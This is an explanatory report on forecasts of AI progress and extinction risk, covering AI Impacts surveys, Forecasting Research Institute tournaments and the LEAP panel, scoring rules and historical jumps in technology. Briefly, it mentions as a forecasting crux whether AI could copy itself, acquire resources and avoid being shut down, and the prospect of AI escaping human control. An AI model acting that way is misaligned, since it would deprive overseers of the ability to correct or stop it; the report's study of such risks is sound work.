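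Known differences in response rates between demographic groups have little effect on the results. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, but they made up only about a tenth of those invited. Even if no woman put the risk at 5% or more, correcting for their lower response rate would only reduce a share of 50% to about 48%. Researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were less likely to reply but gave higher estimates of the risk, so correcting for that would raise the share.

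AI Impacts could narrow the range without relying on assumptions by choosing a few hundred non-respondents at random and offering them more money until, say, 80% had answered. The range would then be 17 points wide instead of 85, plus some sampling error. The present data are enough for Grace's own purpose, however. Even the bottom of the range includes about 1,400 published researchers (half of the 2,778 respondents), which is far too many to claim that nobody in the field is worried.

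### Grading the task forecasts

The survey's forecasts for particular tasks can be checked much sooner than its forecasts of extinction. Respondents estimated when each of 39 tasks would be feasible, meaning one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to. They gave AI at least a 50% chance of being able to do each of the following by 2028: build a payment-processing website from scratch, fine-tune a language model on its own, and write a song that people could not distinguish from a popular musician's new one. Coding agents can already do the two programming tasks. The song is harder to judge because the result depends on who is listening.

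The forecasts for mathematics were far too slow. The combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of proving theorems worthy of top journals within 22 years (by 2045), and of solving a long-standing problem, such as one of the seven that carry a $1 million Millennium Prize, within 27 years (by 2050). *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026) notes that an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven, was announced in September 2026. In November AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the prize problems. Both tasks were therefore feasible within about three years of the survey.

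A 50% chance within 27 years does not mean that an early solution was impossible. If the chance was the same every year, the probability of success within three years was:

1 − 0.5^(3/27) ≈ 7%

A few surprises of this size would be normal among 39 tasks, but respondents expected this one, solving a famous mathematical problem, to take the longest. They expected a machine to install the electrical wiring in a new house ten years earlier. They misjudged the order in which AI would acquire its abilities as well as the speed.

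That makes the HLMI forecast less reliable, but it is unclear whether the forecast date is too early or too late. HLMI requires machines to do every task, so its date depends on the last task they master, and early success in mathematics does not make it easier to automate wiring a house. However, forecasters who were wrong about which task would come last may also be wrong about when the last one will come. Their dates were not quite consistent even in 2023, since they expected machines to surpass people at every task in 2047 but to solve a problem like these only in 2050.

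### The 2024 survey

AI Impacts conducted its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the organisers sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. They analysed 1,580 of these after removing replies from people they had invited by mistake.

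| Survey | Respondents | HLMI: 50% chance by | FAOL: 50% chance by | Median for extinction or similar (general version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 10% |

Both dates moved earlier again, and the gap between them narrowed but was still very large, at 56 years. The median probability of extinction or a similar outcome doubled, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the researchers still disagreed widely. A quarter gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more.

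The median may have risen because the mix of respondents changed, rather than because researchers changed their minds, since the response rate fell from 15% to 10%. Suppose that of every 100 people invited in 2023, six replied that the risk was 10% or more and nine replied that it was lower. If one of the six and four of the nine did not reply the following year, five would remain in each group, and the median would rise to about 10% without anyone revising an estimate. Random dropout would have removed about three of the nine instead of four, so a slight difference in who replies could produce the whole change.

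The sample also probably includes too few researchers from the companies that build the most advanced systems, since those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts samples from. A review of forecasting methods, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), lists experts' direct knowledge of technical progress as the main strength of such surveys, but also mentions the bias towards optimists that AI Impacts described. Employees of the leading companies know most about unreleased models but may be more optimistic than researchers elsewhere, so including more of them would add knowledge but might also add bias.

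Respondents were more worried about misinformation and manipulation than about extinction. Considering the next 30 years, 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% thought the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio also describes a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. These results are compatible, because someone can put a 10% chance on a catastrophe and still worry more about something they consider almost certain.

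Among respondents, 72% supported more safety research, but opinions differed on how fast AI should progress. When asked which worldwide pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster than now, 29% the current pace and 34% slower. Support for "much slower" rose from 5% in 2023 to 9%.

### A reported majority for slowing down

A November 2026 report appeared to show a large shift on this question. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) wrote that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems.

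The description matches a poll by the online publication Cybernews, which questioned 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that nearly 40% wanted to slow development of the most powerful models and 15.7% wanted a temporary halt, about 55% in total. A quarter preferred the current pace. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, all the participants had published or contributed to work on AI, including papers that had not been peer-reviewed.

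A sample this small can't establish that most AI researchers want a slowdown. Even if Cybernews had chosen its 103 participants at random from the whole field, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points, so the true figure could be between 45% and 65%. Non-response could add a much larger error. The poll also came soon after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned over the danger of human extinction, which may have affected people's opinions and their willingness to take part.

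The 55% is well above the 34% who preferred a slower pace in AI Impacts' 2024 survey, and opinion may have changed in the 22 months between the two surveys. But AI Impacts asked about AI progress in general, while Cybernews asked about the most powerful models. Tech Brew (2025) reported on a survey in which four in ten AI researchers said AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, but someone who objects to maximum speed may still be happy with the present pace.

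The Cybernews poll is closer to the earlier results on the risk itself. More than four in ten participants gave at least a 10% chance to an AI catastrophe this century, compared with 51% of AI Impacts' respondents in 2024. The AI Impacts question included disempowerment and mostly had no time limit. Nearly half of the Cybernews participants expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good.

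## Forecasting tournaments and panels: the persuasion tournament and LEAP

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. Unlike the AI Impacts surveys, the tournament gave participants time to deliberate, made their pay depend on their answers, and let them argue with one another. FRI's chief scientist, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, had worked on earlier geopolitical forecasting contests, where he and his collaborators called the most accurate 2% of participants "superforecasters". The tournament brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk in general.

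The call for volunteers, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, described a tournament that would put both groups in the same teams and ask about periods from under three years to more than thirty. From June to October, participants first forecast alone, then joined teams in which they explained their forecasts and commented on other people's. FRI offered rewards for accurate forecasts, for explanations that improved other people's forecasts, and for correctly predicting what other participants would answer.

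Hadshar, in a summary written with the institute, gives the median forecasts for AI:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

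Only about 30 AI experts answered these questions. They put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3%, eight times the superforecasters' estimate. That figure is not directly comparable with the 5% in AI Impacts' survey, which also covered severe disempowerment.

The two groups differed less on spending than their forecasts would lead one to expect. When participants divided an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the dangers, both groups gave AI the largest share. But when they divided $50 billion on the assumption that nobody was yet spending anything, the superforecasters' final answers gave the most to nuclear war. They apparently thought that nuclear war should get more money in total, but that existing spending on AI risk fell further short of what was needed.

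### Rewarding a forecast of extinction

Tournaments usually measure accuracy with a formula such as the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. Someone who believes the probability is q but reports p expects a penalty of:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

The expected penalty is smallest when p equals q, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes an event has a 20% chance of happening expects a penalty of 0.16 for saying 20%, and 0.20 for saying either 0% or 40%.

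The formula fails for human extinction because nobody would be left to impose the first part of the penalty. Only (1 − q)p² remains, which is smallest when p is zero, whatever the forecaster believes. A prize due in 2100 would also motivate few people, and if humanity survived, the two groups' Brier scores would barely differ, at 0.0009 for a forecast of 3% and about 0.00001 for a forecast of 0.38%.

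Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, called ordinary tournaments "misaligned" with the aim of producing useful forecasts of existential risk. They proposed reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting one another's answers. The idea is that if others are thinking carefully, working out the right answer is a good way to guess theirs. FRI used this method for every question about the years after 2030. Each participant gave a personal forecast and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, which FRI could check as soon as the tournament ended. As Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out, most of the money therefore rewarded things other than predicting extinction.

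Reciprocal scoring also gives people a reason to predict the conventional answer. Someone who has found good reason to put the risk at 10%, but thinks everyone else will say 1%, can expect a better score by predicting 1%. The tournament also let participants record their own forecasts, but the reciprocal score depended only on their predictions of what others would say.

The participants who best predicted others' forecasts were also less worried about AI. The median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, who numbered just five. Hadshar mentions evidence that these reciprocal scores correlate with accuracy over short periods, but nobody knows whether this holds over decades. The superforecasters' advantage also came entirely from predicting each other. They were no better than the experts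 at predicting experts, and they belong to a small community whose members have discussed forecasts for years. These results are a reason to lean only slightly towards the lower estimates.

### Why so few people changed their minds

Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Some commenters on the announcement blamed the format. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics, then often waited more than a week for a reply, and by then had forgotten the details. Their team was a dozen people with mostly anonymous usernames. Another had wanted to set up calls because they could not remember ever changing their mind in a comment thread.

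Many experts also dropped out (51%, compared with 19% of superforecasters, according to one commenter). The commenter suggested that experts willing to spend months debating existential risk with strangers are unusually open to strange ideas. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that gives existential risk a high priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The 3% estimate therefore comes from a few experts who were interested enough to join, and it may be well above what most AI experts would say.

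Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer the less charitable explanation that participants looked for evidence to support their existing opinions. Two groups that weighed evidence impartially should have moved towards each other over four months, but this bias would have kept them apart, especially when no result could prove them wrong for decades. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried other people were, which would have lowered their reciprocal scores even if they were right about AI.

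The two groups did not disagree mainly about when advanced AI would arrive. After the tournament, FRI asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or change the world as profoundly, would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' figure had been nine times as high as the superforecasters' and was now six times as high, so dates explain only a small part of the gap. (The follow-up asked about extinction without specifying that AI had to cause it, so the comparison is approximate.)

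Much of the argument was about whether AI could kill almost everyone. Doubters pointed out that millions of people live in very remote places, that an AI would have little reason to use the resources needed to reach them, and that people would fight back. Others replied that AI might use engineered diseases, nuclear weapons or technologies nobody has invented yet, and that it would only have to succeed once.

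### Looking for the cause of the disagreement

In 2023 FRI tried again with a smaller group of 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. A participant who corrected a post on Astral Codex Ten said the sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts. The participants looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds about the risk of a catastrophe by 2100.

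The sceptics' final median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI this century was 0.12%, and the concerned group's was 20%. Neither group had changed its estimate much. One of the best cruxes was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. FRI calculated that learning the answer could be expected to narrow the roughly 20-point gap by about one percentage point.

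The rules of probability make this less surprising. A person's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by their likelihood. A sceptic whose estimate is 0.12% can therefore give at most a 0.6% chance (0.12 ÷ 20) to seeing evidence by 2030 that would raise it to 20%. If they thought such evidence was more likely than that, their estimate should already be higher. The answer to a crux could still change a sceptic's mind completely, but the sceptic must consider this unlikely beforehand.

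The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would severely harm humanity within a thousand years, for example through a major fall in population or widespread misery. Most of the sceptics thus accepted that AI could go badly wrong but doubted that it would cause an existential catastrophe before 2100.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) reported the first results on accuracy, based on 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. Both groups expected too little progress in AI and too much in climate technology.

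The most and least worried participants had largely agreed about the near future, so this tie does not show whether either group is more reliable about extinction by 2100. Their shared underestimate of AI progress is more informative, because it suggests that both groups' dates for advanced AI were too late. But the follow-up answers about AGI by 2070 suggest that correcting the superforecasters' dates would raise their estimate of extinction only to around 1%.

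### Percentages against odds

FRI also surveyed the public and found that the answers depended heavily on how it asked for a probability. When it asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds of "1 in X" and gave examples of other probabilities, such as that of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. Bouchard (2025) calculated in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* that the first answer is 750,000 times the second.

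Percentages may push answers up. People mostly see them used for events with chances between about 5% and 95%, such as election results, so someone who means "extremely unlikely" may write 1% without considering 0.001%. Odds may push answers down, because people associate them with lotteries and lightning. The examples probably added to this by suggesting how small an answer should be. FRI changed the format and the examples together, so its experiment can't separate their effects. One commenter on the tournament's announcement proposed separating them by giving rare examples beside the percentages and common ones, such as a coin landing tails, beside the odds.

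The lower figure is hard to defend as an estimate of the risk. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 from causes such as asteroids and volcanoes at 0.0043%, or about 1 in 23,000. The median answer in the odds format was about 650 times lower, even though it covered every possible cause.

FRI did not test the two formats on the tournament's participants, so it is unknown whether the AI experts would have written "1 in 33" instead of 3%. An FRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, expected the effect to be smaller for the participants, because most of the experts already had opinions and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. A critic answered that "smaller" could still mean a thousandfold difference. The superforecasters did use tiny percentages, putting the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001%, or one in a million.

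### A panel that answers every month

In June 2025 FRI started LEAP, a project designed to produce results sooner. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its group of 339 experts, who forecast the progress and effects of AI in monthly surveys. They include highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and employees of AI companies. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions, and FRI plans to continue the surveys until 2028. Most of the questions are about things that somebody will measure. For example, the median expert expected that generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024, and that AI would use 7% of the country's electricity.

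For many questions, panellists give a low, a middle and a high estimate. They think the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below the low estimate and a 75% chance of falling below the high one. FRI can then compare each panellist's uncertainty with the disagreement between panellists. In the first three surveys, each accounted for about half of the total variation, so considerable uncertainty would remain even if all the experts agreed on their middle estimates. Economists, computer scientists, company employees and policy researchers gave similar answers on average. Most panellists expected much slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies did.

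### The "slow, moderate, rapid" question

One question in the first survey described three possible worlds at the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI could complete about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots in some homes could load a dishwasher. In the rapid one, AI could write prize-worthy novels and do years of research in days. LEAP asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each description in 2030 as the best match for reality. The average answer for the rapid world was 23%, which the report presented as the chance that it would happen.

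Bouchard noticed that the panel had been asked what share of panellists would choose each option, not how likely each option was. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. Similarly, someone who forecasts that 30% of panellists will choose "slow" could be certain of that figure or think it barely more likely than not.

titotal, the physicist who had examined the AI 2027 models, worked through the consequences. Suppose a respondent gives rapid progress a 23% chance. If it happens, they expect 85% of panellists to recognise it, and if it doesn't, they expect 20% to choose "rapid" anyway. The best answer to LEAP's question is then:

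0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 35%

This is the best answer because LEAP scored the question by squared error, which favours the average of the possible results. If it had used absolute error, the best answer would have been 20%. Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and nobody knows how many others did.

By early December 2025 FRI had corrected the report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". The team defended the question on the grounds that people in 2030 may disagree about which world they live in, so a plain probability could never be scored, whereas the panel's votes can be counted. FRI had used a version of this idea before, called reciprocal scoring, and it too mixed a person's view of AI with their view of other people. titotal suggested asking first for the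 plain probability, even though nobody could score it, and then for a prediction about the panel. That seems the better design, though it would make the survey slightly longer. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, also pointed out that its main findings did not depend on this question, and titotal agreed.

Bouchard also complained that even the "slow" world included a lot of progress, which might have pushed people's answers upwards. One of the report's authors replied that some respondents thought the slow world had already arrived. The critics' worry now looks weaker for software, because AI agents often finish jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. But the complaint about method is still valid, since the survey didn't describe a world in which progress had nearly stopped.

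### Too low on benchmarks

LEAP's early forecasts, like the tournament's, underestimated AI progress. In the survey of November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of the problems in LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader cautioned that GPT-5.2 earned this score by solving five of only 15 problems. Earlier models had together solved three, though none had solved more than one. The jump in ability was therefore smaller than the scores suggest, but GPT-5.2 still reached the score forecast for 2030 nearly five years early.

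Something similar happened in spring 2026 with METR's 80% time horizon for software tasks. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

Other forecasters did better on tests of this kind. Epoch AI reviewed 421 people's predictions for the end of 2025. Most of these forecasters were new to AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual best score was 40.7%. They were also almost exactly right about RE-Bench. But they underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test by 20 points, and they expected three AI companies to be earning $16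 billion a year, while the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

Within this group, those who expected advanced AI after 2030 did slightly better than the rest, though the difference could easily be chance. The two projects also used different tests and periods. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that people who expect advanced AI soon are better forecasters. It does show that good forecasts of benchmark scores were possible in 2025, so LEAP's low forecasts can't be excused by saying that nobody could have known.

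### The 2026 forecasts of AGI and catastrophe

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the first repeat of a LEAP question. Panellists rated AI's likely effect by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 means as important as credit cards, 8 as important as electricity and 9 as important as agriculture. The average for experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and for superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89. Most panellists hardly changed their forecasts, and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point.

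The survey also asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as affordable AI that could outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. This wording avoids the mistake in the 2025 question by asking for the chance of an event rather than the size of a vote. The median expert gave an 80% chance, with 2050 as the middle date if it happened.

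The 2050 date therefore assumes that AGI will arrive at some point. With an 80% chance that it ever arrives, and a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050 if it does, the overall chance by 2050 is only 40%. On the same assumption, the experts' median date for a 75% chance was 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% somewhere in the late 2050s.

The superforecasters' views had changed more than the experts' since the earlier tournament. In 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed. In 2026 their conditional median date was 2047, which implies a chance of slightly over 40% by 2050. The experts' forecast was about the same as in 2022, when they gave 45.5%. The two projects had different participants and definitions, but the 25-point gap between the groups on this question had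 essentially disappeared.

The next survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June, covered disasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probability that AI will cause the deaths of more than 10% of people within a five-year period. If AI progress up to 2030 is slow, the probability is 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%. In the rapid case, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk of such a catastrophe this century to AI.

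The institute describes this as a fivefold increase in risk from moving between the two worlds, but part of the increase may have other causes, because governments and companies would probably also behave differently in a world with rapid progress. Combining the two figures into one overall risk also requires the probability of each world, which the disputed 2025 question had failed to measure. If the risk is 10% with rapid progress and 2% otherwise, the overall risk is 4% when rapid progress has a 25% chance and 6% when it has a 50% chance.

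Superforecasters gave a 70% chance that a smaller AI-driven disaster, one that killed at least 50 people or caused $100 billion of damage, would happen by 2050. Experts gave it a 62% chance and the public 35%. Some forecasters expected early disasters of this size to lead to protective laws, which would make a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity less likely.

The median expert also gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension did not count as such a restriction, because Anthropic had already released the models.

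### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

The exact terms of a question mattered even more for mathematics. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem. The median forecasts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave at least 50% and another quarter gave 10% or less.

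On 20 November 2026, 14 months after the survey closed, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was written in a language that lets a computer check every step, and it passed that check. Three months earlier, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* had reported that neither humans nor AI had made progress on the hypothesis itself.

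Yet the LEAP forecast for 2027 will almost certainly resolve as "no". In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Reynolds interviewed Dan Mayland, who helps to run LEAP and had read the rules. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, says so. The institute waits until at least two years after publication and until mathematicians generally accept the proof. For the Poincaré conjecture, the only one of the seven problems it had recognised as solved, recognition took about seven years. Mayland therefore put the probability at only 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

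For 2027, the Brier score penalty will be 0.0004 for his 2% and 0.01 for the median expert's 10%. Mayland will score better because he understood the prize rules, even though AI found a proof before the deadline. The experts' 10% was too high for the question LEAP asked. If they overlooked the waiting period, many of them probably thought they were forecasting whether AI would find a proof by the deadline, and 10% was too low for that.

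The 20% for 2030 is a better guide to what the experts believed about AI, because a proof published by the end of 2028 could still count. If the chance was spread evenly over the 39 months from the survey to that date, the probability of a proof within the first 14 months was:

1 − 0.8^(14/39) ≈ 8%

One result that a forecaster considered 8% likely is weak evidence of poor forecasting, and some experts may have doubted the Clay Institute's speed more than AI's ability. But the AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem had been announced two months before, and a second success makes it harder to attribute the low forecasts' failure to bad luck.

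LEAP also recorded people's reasons, which can be judged without waiting for the Clay Institute. Many people who gave low forecasts argued that language models only recombine known techniques, and that solving a Millennium problem would require deep new concepts or an entirely new kind of AI. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is strong evidence against this. People who gave high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year and a half. Those with low forecasts tended to dismiss such statements or ignore them. The Navier–Stokes announcement came about 20 months later, so taking Hassabis seriously would have led to a better forecast than assuming he was exaggerating.

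A small group of forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, expected a solution slightly sooner than the LEAP experts, whose medians imply that the chance reaches 50% in the late 2030s. In June 2026, the median of 17 forecasts on the Metaculus question *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035. Their question was also stricter, requiring that the AI work independently and that the solution be published in a peer-reviewed journal. Alpöge guided Claude's approach for part of the work, so the proof may not qualify.

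LEAP's forecasts for 2030 are still unresolved. Mayland's 40% will score better than the median expert's 20% if the Clay Institute accepts either proof by then. If acceptance takes as long as it did for the Poincaré conjecture, the experts will score better because of the institute's timing, which has nothing to do with AI.

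## Counting past technologies: sudden jumps and technologies not pursued

Forecasts of advanced AI depend on whether progress will follow its past trend or jump suddenly. People can notice problems and respond during gradual progress, but a sudden jump might leave them no time. In 2015 AI Impacts was searching history for technologies that had improved abruptly, and Discover reported that the project would pay $50 to $500 for strong examples. Grace (2015) explained that some observers expected a jump in AI because a single insight can transform software, a new algorithm needs no new factories, and AI might speed up its own development.

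### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures the size of a sudden advance as the number of years the earlier trend would have needed to produce the same progress, minus the years that actually passed. It counts the advance as a discontinuity if the result is more than ten years, and as a large one if it is more than 100.

Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough, provide a good example. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, the highest temperature at which any known material could do this was 35 kelvins (degrees above absolute zero) in 1986 and 93 in 1987. Until then the record had risen by an average of 0.41 kelvins a year, so the size of the jump was:

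(93 − 35) ÷ 0.41 − 1 ≈ 140 years

The answer depends on the assumed shape of the trend. AI Impacts used a straight line, as it usually does when a record has not been curving upwards. If it had instead assumed a constant percentage growth each year from 4.2 kelvins in 1911, the 1987 discovery would have been only about 34 years ahead of the trend and would not have counted as large.

The project's main page, AI Impacts (2015), last revised in 2021, lists 88 discontinuities in 38 trends, 39 of them large. Many were departures from trends too sparse or erratic to extend with confidence, so the researchers also judged which jumps were "robust", meaning clear breaks from an established trend. They found 14 large, robust jumps in 12 of the trends, or 32%. Because one event can break several records, only ten events caused these jumps, including the Pyramid of Djoser, the first telegraph cable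 across the Atlantic and the first nuclear weapons. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, wrote that she would be surprised if further checking added or removed more than three.

Grace also noticed that 15 of the trends had sharply changed speed at some point, and that in 14 of these a change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the superconductor record rose by 5.7 kelvins a year from 1986. A jump may therefore be a sign of more fast progress, though she cautioned that this was a quick observation that needed checking.

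### From past jumps to a probability for AI

These results can produce very different base rates for AI. Large, robust jumps occurred about 0.1% of the time per trend per year, so the chance of at least one in a given trend over 20 years is:

1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2%

But about 14% of the progress in an average trend came from such jumps. On that basis, a particular advance, such as AI matching the best human researchers, has about a 14% chance of arriving in a sudden jump. The yearly rate is lower partly because it includes long periods when little happened. The tallest structures, for instance, took 7,000 years to grow from five metres to 13. AI is improving quickly, so 14% seems the better starting point, but it is probably too high because AI Impacts went looking for jumps.

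The researchers began with about 90 suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, and they describe their results as a loose upper bound for similar trends. Suppose only 5% of all trends contain a large jump, but people are ten times as likely to suggest those trends as any others. The share of suggested trends with a large jump would then be:

(0.05 × 10) ÷ (0.05 × 10 + 0.95) ≈ 34%

AI Impacts found a similar figure, 32%, so its result is compatible with large jumps being rare. Measuring the bias would require a random sample of trends, which is hard to assemble because good historical data is scarce.

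Researchers also choose the metric after they know what happened. The first Atlantic telegraph cable was 2,085 years ahead of the trend in the speed of sending a 140-character message across the Atlantic. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per unit of weight, but not clearly ahead in cost.

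Narrowing the reference class changes the base rate of large jumps. AI Impacts found them in 11 of 16 trends in product features, such as the size of a ship, but in none of the six trends that roughly measured how well a product served its purpose. It isn't obvious which group an AI benchmark belongs to. Six trends are also too few to rule out jumps in the second group. If 30% of such trends had one, there would still be a 12% chance of finding none in a sample of six.

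The study's two AI trends, in chess ratings and image recognition, had no jumps of even ten years. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because measuring jumps in years of progress at the previous rate makes them look small in fast-moving fields. In April 2026, Kokotajlo estimated that the time horizon METR measures was doubling every four months. At that rate, an overnight jump from three hours to a working year of 2,000 hours would be about 9.4 doublings, or just over three years of progress. AI Impacts' definition would not count this as a discontinuity, even though AI could suddenly do projects that take a person a year.

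The study is more useful for explaining how jumps happen. In 1919 two British aviators made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. Their speed of 106 knots was, by AI Impacts' calculation, 351 years ahead of the trend in passenger speed. Planes had been improving for 16 years, but their speed made no difference to the Atlantic record until one could fly the whole way. High-level machine intelligence, as the AI Impacts surveys define it, has a similar threshold because it requires machines to do every task, so it could arrive suddenly even if each skill improved smoothly.

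Grace thinks people who followed the speed of rockets could have predicted the sudden arrival of intercontinental missiles. Tracking separate AI skills might give a similar warning, but engineers knew how far a missile had to fly, whereas nobody knows what level of ability would let AI take over research or escape human control. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues more generally that people can often extend a trend line successfully for a year or two but don't know which height on it corresponds to an important change in the world.

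### Technologies that people held back from

Even if a jump is possible, people could decide not to build the AI that would cause it. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. It has published studies of three such cases, which AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* summarises:

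| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value forgone | Resistance dates from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Large countries and global organisations | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | 1974 or 2006 |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | 1964 (US), 1987 (Italy), 2011 (Germany) |
| Vaccine challenge trials | Drug companies and ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives during COVID-19 | 1974 |

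Jeffrey Heninger, who wrote all three studies, covered nuclear power in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023). France gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power. Italy closed its plants after a 1987 referendum prompted by the Chernobyl disaster, and 94% of voters rejected a plan for new ones in 2011. In the United States, regulators kept tightening safety rules, and reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s.

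Heninger estimated the American loss by assuming that, under different rules, nuclear power could cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal. If a fifth of the country's electricity, or 800 million megawatt-hours a year, switched from coal to nuclear, the direct saving would be:

800 million × $20 = $16 billion a year

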